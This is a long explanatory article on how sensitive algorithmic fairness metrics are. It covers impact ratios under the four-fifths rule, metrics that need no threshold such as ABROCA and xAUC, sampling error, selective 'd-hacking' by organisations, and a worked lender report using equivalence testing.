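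After the correction, about 40 of the 46 positions that had shown adverse impact against Hispanic applicants no longer show it, compared with only about 54 of the 136 that had shown it against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the corrected figures as their main result, but add that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

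Even the corrected figures probably include somewhat more false alarms than the procedure is meant to allow. The test compares each group with whichever group had the highest rate in the sample, and that rate is likely to be high partly by chance. With four equally large groups and no true differences, a given group would fall significantly below the highest rate about 6% of the time, rather than the intended 2.5%.

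This is unlikely to explain the main finding, because many of the disparities were large. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them. If these applications had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in each position, 11,513 more would have been recommended, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The researchers also think they undercounted the total, because about 60% of applicants did not report a race.

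The results still depend on the cut-off of 0.5. Some employers asked pymetrics to divide the recommended applicants into groups such as "recommend" and "highly recommend". An employer that interviewed only the highest group would in effect be using a different cut-off, and would probably have a different impact ratio. A ratio below 0.80 also does not establish that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well.

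### One failure in 34 tests

The pass mark was much closer to the result in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models make different decisions about otherwise identical people. The researchers wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names in turn, chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They then calculated impact ratios for 34 combinations of model, task and prompt.

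Only one ratio was below 0.80. When Anthropic's Sonnet decided directly which job candidates to advance, it chose 50.0% of those with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.774. The model judged each group's 24 profiles twice, so the rates are 24 and 31 out of 48 decisions. One more positive decision for the white male names would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

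Morla and colleagues consider this a screening result, not a finding of adverse impact. They selected the 24 profiles deliberately, so the profiles don't represent any population of applicants, and the model was not making decisions about real people. They also note that the four-fifths calculation ignores sampling error, which is likely to push the ratio below 0.80 in small samples.

Six independent groups of 48 would produce a ratio below 0.80 most of the time even if their true rates were equal. The researchers probably saw so few ratios that low because all six groups had the same profiles. Strong candidates usually advance and weak ones usually don't, whatever the name, so chance differences come mainly from the borderline profiles.

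The researchers separately tested for differences in the models' scores. For each profile, they shuffled the six group labels among the scores, then checked whether the real labels separated the groups' average scores more than random labels did. The table compares some of the hiring results with the impact ratios.

| Model and prompt | Impact ratio | Significant difference in scores? |
|---|---|---|
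| Sonnet, direct decision | 0.77 | yes |
| Sonnet, simulated panel discussion | 0.88 | yes |
| Fable, simulated panel discussion | 0.94 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct decision | 0.97 | yes |
| Haiku, step-by-step reasoning | 0.83 | no |

The pass mark would have missed three of the four significant differences, and whether Sonnet passes depends on the prompt. But the significant differences were small. The highest and lowest group averages were at most 2.7 points out of 100 apart. A consistent difference in scores may change few decisions, and an impact ratio can approach 0.80 even when no group consistently scores higher than another.

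### Copying 0.80 to other settings

The four-fifths rule was written for employment, but computer scientists have turned it into a general test. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how researchers defined any dataset with a ratio of 0.80 or less as having "disparate impact". Developers of popular fairness software then adopted the metric. In law, disparate impact is a conclusion that a court or regulator reaches after considering the relevant population, the statistical evidence, the employer's justification and the alternatives.

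The copied metric also differs from the original rule in its arithmetic. The Guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but the metric compares a minority with the majority. Suppose the lender had accepted 35% of group A, the majority, and 50% of group B. Group A would fail the original rule with a ratio of 0.70, but the lender would pass the metric with a ratio of 50/35 = 1.43. A ratio of exactly 0.80, which the lender would get by accepting 80 people from group B, satisfies the four-fifths rule but counts as "disparate impact" by the metric.

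Some researchers apply the same limit to error rates. Majumder and colleagues, for instance, counted a ratio of false negative rates as fair if it was between 0.8 and 1.2. The lender's ratio of true positive rates is 0.94, but its ratio of false negative rates for the same decisions is exactly 0.80 (20% divided by 25%). Nothing in the history of the hiring rule justifies 0.80 as the limit for either ratio.

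Watkins and colleagues also report that courts give the rule little weight. Judges prefer significance tests, partly because these give more consistent results, and a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges must still decide what to do when accepted tests occasionally disagree, or when the parties dispute whom to compare. For firefighters hired to serve Brooklyn, the relevant population might be Brooklyn or all of New York City.

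The best defence of the rule is that regulators can enforce it. According to Watkins and colleagues, agencies with limited resources use it outside court, and Morla and colleagues say that ignoring sampling error makes it usable in enforcement. An employer can calculate the ratio from four numbers and knows the limit in advance. A significance test can flag a trivial difference just because an employer has a huge number of applicants, but the rule doesn't. These are good reasons to use 0.80 to decide which cases deserve a closer look, but weaker reasons to let software issue a final verdict, especially without the Guidelines' exceptions for small numbers.

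### The rule's legal status

As of early December 2026, the Guidelines appear to remain in force, but the federal government is moving to withdraw them. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to make race-based decisions. The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. In July, the EEOC announced plans to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive provisions and, in a separate proposal, their record-keeping requirements. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November for the final rule on the interpretive provisions and January 2027 for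 it to take effect. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have followed. Because Title VII is unchanged, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims even if the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines.

### Publishing ratios without a pass mark

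New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios from annual audits covering sex and race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with it, although the employer may still face a claim under anti-discrimination laws.

A small change in the ratio therefore can't make a lawful audit unlawful. Readers may still apply the 0.80 mark, and the city doesn't require confidence intervals, which would show them how uncertain the ratio is. The city's rules let auditors omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's percentage is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group just under that limit has nearly 2,000 people, which may be enough for a reliable ratio. In an audit of 200 applicants, auditors must report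 a ratio even for a group of four.

The published ratio may also combine very different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's example calculation appears to pool a vendor's data from several employers. Using that method, pymetrics could have published ratios of 0.90 or higher for all four racial groups, although about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

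## Do metrics that need no threshold solve the problem?

If a fairness metric is unstable because it depends on a threshold, an auditor could compare the groups' scores directly instead. Han and colleagues argue for this because a gap of zero at one threshold doesn't mean that the groups' scores are alike.

In their four-person example, one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the other has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. As the threshold rises, the gap between the groups appears and disappears twice.

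| Threshold | First group selected | Second group selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or lower | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.35, up to 0.45 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.55 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.65 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Above 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Comparing average scores needs no threshold, but it can miss large differences in selection rates. In another of their examples, four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 selects 20% of the first group and 100% of the second.

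### Two areas between curves

Han and colleagues propose two metrics that are zero only when the groups have identical score distributions. With F for a group's cumulative share and f for its score density, as before, they are

area between cumulative curves = ∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

area between density curves = ∫₀¹ |f_A(t) − f_B(t)| dt

The cumulative shares at t differ by the demographic parity gap, so the first area is the average size of that gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the four-person example, the gap is 50 points over a fifth of the scale and zero elsewhere, so the area is 0.10, an average gap of 10 points. The second area measures how little the two distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they have no scores in common.

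To see whether the new metrics would change conclusions about fairness methods, Han and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network. The first had no fairness adjustment, and the second had a penalty on the difference in average scores between groups. The third used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict people's group from their scores and the classifier is trained to prevent this. The table gives average results over ten runs for men and women in US employment data.

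| | No adjustment | Penalty on average scores | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| Demographic parity gap | 5.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Difference in average scores | 6.7 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Area between cumulative curves | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Area between density curves | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The penalty looks slightly better than adversarial training on the two older metrics, but much worse on the new ones. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated how much accuracy classifiers lose when they are made fairer. But some of the adversarial models may have achieved similar scores by learning very little. On the Adult income data, with sex as the protected characteristic, their accuracy averaged 76.3%, while predicting a low income for everybody would give about 75%.

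### Stability under small score changes

The area between cumulative curves is much more stable than a gap at one threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same quantity and proved that it equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. In the four-person example, the scores would match if both scores in the first group rose by 0.10, so the distance is 0.10.

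Suppose every score moves by at most e, and write A′ and B′ for the groups' scores afterwards. Each group's new scores are then within a distance e of its old ones. Distances satisfy the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so

W(A′, B′) ≤ W(A′, A) + W(A, B) + W(B, B′) ≤ W(A, B) + 2e

where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The same argument in reverse shows that the distance can't fall by more than 2e either. Errors of up to 0.01 can therefore change the average gap by at most 2 percentage points, however many people score near any particular threshold. The lender's gap at a threshold of 0.50 could move by 3.5 points, and a gap could move by 100 points if everyone scored close to the threshold.

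The difference in average scores has the same limit, because each group's average moves by at most e.

A very small change in scores can greatly change the area between two groups' density curves. Suppose both groups' scores follow the same bell curve, centred on 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the area is 0. If group B's scores all rise by 0.001, the two curves hardly overlap and the area rises to almost 2, its maximum. The area between the cumulative curves rises only to 0.001.

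The result also depends on how the auditor draws the density curves. A test sample contains separate scores, so the auditor has to smooth them into a curve, usually by replacing each score with a small bell curve and averaging. In the example, bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.0005 would give an area of about 1.35, while a standard deviation of 0.05 would give 0.016. Han and colleagues' published code chooses the width automatically, but it makes the bell curves narrower when the scores are close together, so it would still report an area near 2.

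Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. For the adversarial models on the Adult data, the average scores of men and women differed by only 0.56 points, but the area between the density curves averaged 0.88 (with a standard deviation of 0.43 between runs), almost as much as the unadjusted model's 0.99. The models probably gave nearly everyone a similar score, so slight differences between the groups produced a large area between the curves.

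### Large gaps behind a small average

The area between two groups' cumulative curves can be small even when there is a large gap between the groups at the threshold an organisation uses. The area for groups C and D is only 0.10, but their selection rates differ by 38.3 points at a threshold of 0.50.

A developer can also shrink this area without changing any decisions. Halving every score's distance from 0.50 reduces the area for groups C and D to 0.05, but the same people pass a threshold of 0.50. The area between density curves stays at 0.77 because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Han and colleagues consider this independence desirable, but only the less stable of their two metrics has it.

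Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, found that averaging over thresholds can rank two models misleadingly. On the Adult data, the area between cumulative curves was 0.066 for a model trained with an existing fairness method and 0.072 for a model trained with their own method. But the largest gap between men's and women's selection rates at any threshold was 24.0 percentage points for the first model and 13.6 for the second.

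Jin and colleagues propose reporting the largest gap instead. This protects against an unlucky choice of threshold, but it is as unstable as the area between density curves. In the example with tightly clustered scores, a shift of 0.001 would raise the largest gap from zero to nearly 100 points. They therefore replace the gap at each threshold with the smallest gap within a distance ε of it, and then take the largest of these values. This prevents a narrow cluster of scores from dominating the result, but it can also hide gaps that matter. With ε = 0.06, the four-person example gets a value of zero, although its gap is 50 points for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.65.

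An average over the whole scale also includes many useless thresholds. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports that at thresholds below 0.3 on COMPAS and below 0.2 on German Credit, its models gave almost everyone the same decision, which made disparities between groups trivially small. Including such thresholds lowers the average disparity without helping an auditor assess decisions that someone might make.

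Metrics that need no threshold are still subject to sampling error. The area between two groups' cumulative score curves can't be negative, so chance makes it positive even when the groups' true distributions are identical. If both groups' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a test of 1,000 people from one group and 200 from the other would give an average area of about 0.024. With 50 people from each, it would be about 0.063. An auditor therefore has to compare the result with what chance would produce, rather than with zero. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) develops a test for approximately equal distributions, on the grounds that exact equality is nearly always impossible when usefulness also matters.

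### Ratios of densities

Some models predict an amount, such as a student's grade average or a patient's medical costs, that doesn't need to be turned into a yes-or-no decision. One way to measure their fairness is to divide the density of predictions in one group by the density in the other at each predicted value. If the ratio is 1 everywhere, the groups have the same distribution of predictions.

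Researchers often estimate the ratio with a second classifier, which uses the model's prediction for a person to estimate the probability p that the person belongs to the first group. If the groups are equally large, the ratio for that person is p / (1 − p). The metric is the average of these ratios. When p rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the ratio rises from 999 to 9,999, so a few people can dominate the average.

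Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested how much the choice of auxiliary classifier matters. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets and ranked the models by fairness. Logistic regression and two close variants gave similar rankings. But when the researchers compared logistic regression with a version that can fit curved boundaries, the rank correlations for the measure of equal distributions were only 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones.)

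For one model that predicted crime rates, 112 of the auxiliary classifier's probabilities were above 0.999. The researchers tried capping them.

| Highest probability allowed | Average density ratio |
|---|---|
| No cap | 79.78 |
| 0.999 | 46.17 |
| 0.99 | 8.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 |

The same predictions could therefore look extremely unequal or almost perfectly fair, depending on a technical setting.

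Almajed and colleagues then generated 40 synthetic datasets of 1,000 points each, half from each group. Both groups had bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between their means rose from 0 to 3.9. The rank correlation between logistic regression and the more flexible version was 0.94 for the ten datasets with the closest means and −0.12 for the ten with the most distant means. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 raised the second correlation to 0.98, but on the real datasets it sometimes increased agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. The researchers didn't check whether the capped values were closer to the true ones, and methods can agree because a cap removes the same information from all of them.

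A better auxiliary classifier would not fix the problem, because the average ratio can be extreme even when the densities are known exactly. For two groups like those in the synthetic data, it would be about 1.9 if their means were one standard deviation apart and about 4,050 if they were three apart. A sample of 1,000 would rarely contain enough extreme cases to estimate the second figure well.

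### Comparing ROC curves

The distribution metrics so far do not account for who was actually creditworthy. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does, by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Two groups can have the same area under the curve (AUC) even if the score works better for one group at high thresholds and for the other at low ones. Education researchers therefore often use ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, where such differences do not cancel out.

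ABROCA compares the groups' true positive rates at the same false positive rate, which may require a different threshold for each group. If only group B's scores fell by 0.01, the lender's true positive rate gap would grow from 5 to 10 points. ABROCA wouldn't change, because group B's members would keep their order and the group's ROC curve would stay the same. An ABROCA of zero therefore doesn't mean that the groups have equal error rates at a shared threshold.

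Small samples inflate ABROCA too. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups with the same true ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, the middle 95% of results started at 0.03, so a researcher who treated that range as an ordinary confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the groups differed. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data.

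*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a larger ABROCA than the real data. With 1,000 test cases split equally between the groups, this test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. With a difference of 0.05, the chance was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. The true ROC curves in these simulations differed only in overall AUC and did not cross, so the simulations don't test ABROCA where it should be most useful.

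The cross-group AUC, or xAUC, does change when one group's scores shift. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen negative person from the other. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on COMPAS data and found similar AUCs for Black defendants (0.737) and white defendants (0.701), but very different xAUCs. A Black defendant who did not reoffend had a 60.4% chance of ranking as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently. With the groups reversed, the chance was 81.3%.

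This difference matters if a court or social service uses the score to decide whom to help first. But it does not show that the score is wrong for either group. Kallus and Zhou found the model well calibrated for both, and a gap like this can arise when the groups' risk is distributed differently, as gaps in ordinary error rates do.

AUC and xAUC are also less stable than the area between cumulative curves, because they depend only on the order of the scores. If every creditworthy applicant scored 0.501 and every other applicant scored 0.500, the AUC would be 1. Lowering the creditworthy applicants' scores by 0.002 would reduce the AUC to 0.

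### Averaging over plausible thresholds

An auditor could instead average the gap over the thresholds an organisation might realistically use. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, describe a bank that doesn't yet know its exact threshold but intends to keep its false positive rate low. In their illustration, two groups have the same AUC but very different true positive rates at low false positive rates. Vogel et al. therefore train the score to meet fairness conditions at chosen points on the ROC curves, so that it is fair for a range of thresholds instead of only on average.

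For an audit, the corresponding figure for thresholds from a to b is

average gap = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ₐᵇ |R_A(t) − R_B(t)| dt

where R is a group's selection rate. The lender might consider thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55. If its score is an accurate probability, these suit a lender that loses between 0.82 and 1.22 times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If the score densities of 1.0 and 2.5 hold throughout the range, the gap rises steadily from 1.5 points at 0.45 to 16.5 at 0.55, with an average of 9.

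The average gap happens to equal the gap at a threshold of 0.50, so the average alone would hide how much the gap depends on the threshold. The lowest and highest gaps in the range show how much it varies.

Averaging does help when many people have the same score. If the lender rounds its scores to one decimal place and every score then falls by 0.001, the gap at a threshold of 0.50 rises from 1.5 points to 16.5, but the average gap over the range rises only from 9 points to 9.15.

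If every score moves by at most e, the average gap over thresholds from a to b can change by at most 2e / (b − a). Averaging over the whole scale gives the earlier limit of 2e. A narrower range describes the lender's likely decisions better but gives a weaker guarantee, and a single threshold gives none.

None of these metrics can replace the gap measured at the threshold in use, because that threshold determines which applicants get loans. They are more useful for assessing a score before anyone has chosen a threshold, or when organisations will use different thresholds.

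| Metric | What it measures | Most it can change if scores move by at most e |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at one threshold | difference in the decisions actually made | no useful limit |
| Difference in average scores | whether one group scores higher on average | 2e |
| Area between cumulative curves | average gap over every threshold | 2e |
| Average gap from a to b | average gap over thresholds that someone might use | 2e / (b − a) |
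| Largest gap at any threshold | the worst result that a choice of threshold could produce | no useful limit |
| Area between density curves | how little the groups' scores overlap | no useful limit |
| ABROCA | whether the score separates outcomes equally well within each group | no useful limit |
| Difference in xAUC | whether ranking mistakes between groups favour one of them | no useful limit |

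## How should fairness be reported when the metric is this sensitive?

A fairness report should include the gap at the threshold in use and enough information for a reader to judge how easily the gap could have been different. How much information is enough depends on what the organisation claims.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose someone claims only that the lender's model treated these 1,200 applicants unequally. The counts settle that without a confidence interval. (Whether the difference was justified is a separate question.)

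A claim about how the same model will treat future applicants needs a confidence interval and a reason to think those applicants will resemble the ones tested, because the interval does not allow for a change in who applies. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, using methods meant to equalise selection rates between men and women. They then tested the models on a more rural part of the Boston area. In Suffolk County, the random forest had the smallest gap, 1.0 percentage points, followed by a support vector machine (another standard type of classifier) at 1.1. In the new area, their gaps were 5.9 and 2.7 points, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6.

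To show that a training method produces fairer models, researchers need to train several models with each method they compare. In Tomar's audit, a fixed rule picked the best of five ways to train or adjust a model. Rerunning the whole audit with a new seed and data sample changed the pick in 53.8% of pairs of runs. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed it in 37.3% of comparisons. A reader who saw only the second figure would probably attribute those changes to the missing labels, although an ordinary rerun changed the pick more often.

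For this reason, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) bases its main conclusions on five seeds. For each seed, it checks whether the interval for the change in the demographic parity gap includes zero. If all or nearly all of the intervals do, it treats the result as "no detectable change". In one comparison, though, the protected group has only 59 documents, so a sizeable change could go undetected with every seed.

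### A reporting procedure

1. Fix the metric, the groups, any pass mark and the threshold before seeing the test results, and choose the threshold on separate data, so that a small gap isn't partly the result of a lucky choice.
2. Publish the four counts in every group's confusion matrix. As Barrainkua and colleagues point out, these counts are enough to calculate any metric of this kind and its uncertainty, so a reader who prefers another metric can work it out.
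3. Plot each gap over the thresholds that the organisation might use, and mark the current one. A single figure hides whether the gap is flat or steep at that point.
4. State the share of each group in the threshold band, for example within 0.01 of the threshold. This tells readers how many decisions score errors of that size could change, which a stable gap can conceal.
5. If there is a pass mark, state the smallest number of flips that would reverse the verdict. Most readers will find "three people" easier to understand than a score density.
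6. Give an interval for each gap and state what it holds fixed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, does this well. It resamples its test set 5,000 times with each method's learned parameters held fixed, and explains that the intervals therefore cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not in retraining.
7. If the claim concerns a training method, repeat the test on retrained models and publish every result. An average can hide large gaps in opposite directions, as the work of Cooper and colleagues showed.
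8. Write "cannot be determined" where a group is too small. Ferrara and colleagues call the range of group sizes at which even the most extreme result would be insignificant the "no-power" zone. If an auditor writes "no violation found" for such a group, readers may take it as good news.

### The lender's report

If the lender had fixed its threshold of 0.50 in advance, using data from other applicants, its report could begin with the counts, including those at 0.51.

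| Threshold | Group | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.50 | B | 60 | 22 | 20 | 98 |
| 0.51 | A | 395 | 95 | 105 | 405 |
| 0.51 | B | 56 | 21 | 24 | 99 |

The metrics follow from these counts, with 95% intervals in brackets and gaps in percentage points.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
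| Impact ratio | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.95) |
| Demographic parity gap | 9 (1.5 to 16.5) | 10.5 (3 to 18) |
| True positive rate gap | 5 (−5 to 15) | 9 (−2 to 20) |
| False positive rate gap | 1.7 (−6 to 9) | 1.5 (−6 to 9) |
| Precision gap | 6.8 (−3 to 17) | 7.9 (−3 to 18) |

The text could then be short. (The figures for 0.45 and 0.55 assume that the score densities stay the same across that range, and the size of the threshold band assumes the same densities just below 0.50. A real lender would count the applicants.)

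> At a threshold of 0.50, the model accepted 50% of group A and 41% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.82, above the pass mark of 0.80. Three fewer acceptances in group B would bring the ratio below the pass mark, and five accepted applicants from group B scored less than 0.01 above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.51, the ratio is 0.79. As the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.63. In group A, 2% of applicants scored within 0.01 of the threshold, compared with 5% in group B. This test cannot determine whether creditworthy applicants from group B are less likely to get a loan than those from group A. The intervals account only for the choice of test applicants. The lender tested one model and makes no claim about retrained versions.

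The lender could instead have published "impact ratio 0.82, pass", which is also true. But a manager who read only that might raise the threshold to 0.51 without realising that the model would then fail. A customer comparing lenders might prefer this one to a competitor with a ratio of 0.79, although the difference could come down to three people. The lender still passes in the longer report, which would be just as useful to a lender that had narrowly failed.

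### Picking a favourable result

Anyone who is free to choose the threshold, seed, metric or grouping after seeing the results can often find a favourable number. The lender could advertise its false positive rate gap of 1.7 points and leave out the precision gap of 6.8 points, or quote the impact ratio of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.45.

Black and colleagues call such selection "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, and demonstrate it by varying how the data is split. They randomly divided Boston mortgage data into training and test sets in ten ways. For each split, they trained four types of model to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women.

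| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one selected split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had about twice the gap of any other model on average, but the smallest gap of the four on the selected split. A company that published only that split would present its worst option as its best, and a careless developer could do the same by accident. Each split changes both the training data and the test sample, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Black and colleagues found a similar reversal on German Credit, where the gap for logistic regression fell from an average of 9.2 points to 0.8. The four averages there were within about a point of one another, though, so no model was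 clearly the worst.

The choice of groups can matter even more. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and calculated each model's equalized odds gap in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied whether to combine racial minorities into one group, whether to leave out small groups, and which people to test, such as only those in San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps were at least 90 percentage points apart. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 64 points under the standard evaluation and zero under the most favourable one. Tiny groups probably account for much of this range, since the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data.

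Fairness metrics can also disagree about which group is worse off. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a classifier to predict how much health care people use, then compared its results for Black and white people on 12 metrics. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people.

They also show that a correction for multiple comparisons could help hide a gap. The true positive rate gap by race was 12.1 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data, the interval included zero. That correction suits someone who searches all 134 attributes for any gap. But a company that knew about a racial gap could add irrelevant attributes to its audit until the gap was no longer significant, so the list of groups needs to be fixed in advance too.

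Researchers disagree about how many metrics to publish. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every metric they tested. Meding and Hagendorff worry that a long list of contradictory metrics makes fairness look relative, and generally prefer to report only those with a good justification. Publishing the confusion matrices largely resolves this disagreement for threshold-based metrics, because the organisation can name and justify one main metric in advance while readers can still calculate the others.

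Black and colleagues recommend that organisations register their planned tests beforehand and keep a record of every analysis. A dishonest company could still run the tests privately before registering them, so Black and colleagues also suggest that regulators test models on a population the company has not seen, and replace that population regularly so that developers can't gradually fit their models to it. Simson and colleagues propose a multiverse analysis, which publishes the results of all the reasonable choices so that readers can see whether the headline figure is typical or unusually favourable.

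### What software reports by default

Fairlearn's functions for the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps each return a single number. Its more general tool, MetricFrame, calculates any chosen metric for each group. According to Fairlearn's release notes, *v0.10.0* added bootstrap intervals to MetricFrame. They are off by default, and according to the documentation, the user has to specify both the number of bootstrap samples and the ends of the interval. Meding and Hagendorff wrote in 2023 that they knew of no standard fairness package that gave intervals by default, and Fairlearn still does not.

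The rest of the reporting procedure is mostly up to the user. For a threshold-based metric, MetricFrame starts from decisions the user has already made, so to plot a gap over many thresholds, the user has to apply each threshold to the scores and rerun the calculation. The tool has no information about how the user chose the threshold or how many people scored close to it.

Fairlearn's gaps are never negative, so their intervals will almost always exclude zero. For the lender's false positive rate gap of 1.7 points, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 10 points. The interval for the signed gap is −6 to 9 points, so the data are compatible with no gap. A user who wants to know whether a gap could be zero should bootstrap the signed difference.

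Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* guide says about 100 bootstrap samples can give reasonable estimates. With that many, only two or three samples fall beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the endpoints will be imprecise.

Other toolkits put more emphasis on uncertainty. *Fairmetrics* (2025) introduces an R package that calculates bootstrap intervals for differences and ratios. It says existing software offers only single estimates and plots, which overlooks Fairlearn's option. EquiBoots uses the bootstrap to test differences between groups and corrects for multiple comparisons.

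### Showing that a gap is small

A company could use wide intervals as an excuse to do nothing. The interval for the lender's true positive rate gap runs from −5 to 15 points, so the lender could point out that nobody has proved a gap exists. Under an ordinary significance test, it would even benefit from testing fewer people, because a smaller sample widens the interval.

A regulator can remove this advantage by requiring the company to show that the gap is small. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine have nearly the same effect. The auditor first sets a tolerance d. One test then asks whether the data rule out a gap of d or more in favour of group A, and another asks the same for group B. The company passes only if the data rule out both. With each test at the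 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval

gap ± 1.645 × standard error

to lie between −d and d. Huang and Hooker's procedure has three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. One way to apply this to the lender is to count a gap as a fail if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, and as undetermined if the interval crosses the edge. A tolerance of 10 points gives these results.

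| At threshold 0.50 | 90% interval | Is the gap within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 2.7 to 15.3 | cannot be determined |
| True positive rate gap | −3.5 to 13.5 | cannot be determined |
| False positive rate gap | −4.8 to 8.2 | yes |
| Precision gap | −1.7 to 15.4 | cannot be determined |

None of the last three gaps is statistically significant, but the gap in false positive rate is the only one the data show to be small.

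The lender now has a reason to test more people. If both groups' true positive rates were really 80%, a test of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that the gap was within 10 points. With four times as many applicants, the chance would be about 99%.

Allowing a third verdict, "cannot be determined", also makes the result less sensitive to small changes. The 90% interval for the lender's impact ratio is 0.71 to 0.95, so we can't tell from the data whether the true ratio is above 0.80. The verdict stays the same if group B loses three acceptances or the threshold moves to 0.51. A result near the edge of the tolerance can still change, but usually between "pass" and "cannot be determined" rather than between "pass" and "fail".

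Huang and Hooker applied their procedure to the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 failed, with minority areas paying $34 to $158 a year more than white areas of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration and not a definitive audit, because the data cover zip codes rather than individual customers. They also tested whether the insurers' rating factors acted as a proxy for race. They detected no proxy effect at any insurer with the usual formula, because it overstated the uncertainty. With a corrected formula, the effect was statistically significant for all 34 insurers but exceeded the limit for practical importance for only 16.

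A fairness test can set a tolerance for disparity without requiring the company to prove that it meets it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a disparity lies within a tolerance, but starts by assuming that it does. If there is too little data to reject that assumption, the result doesn't show that the disparity is small.

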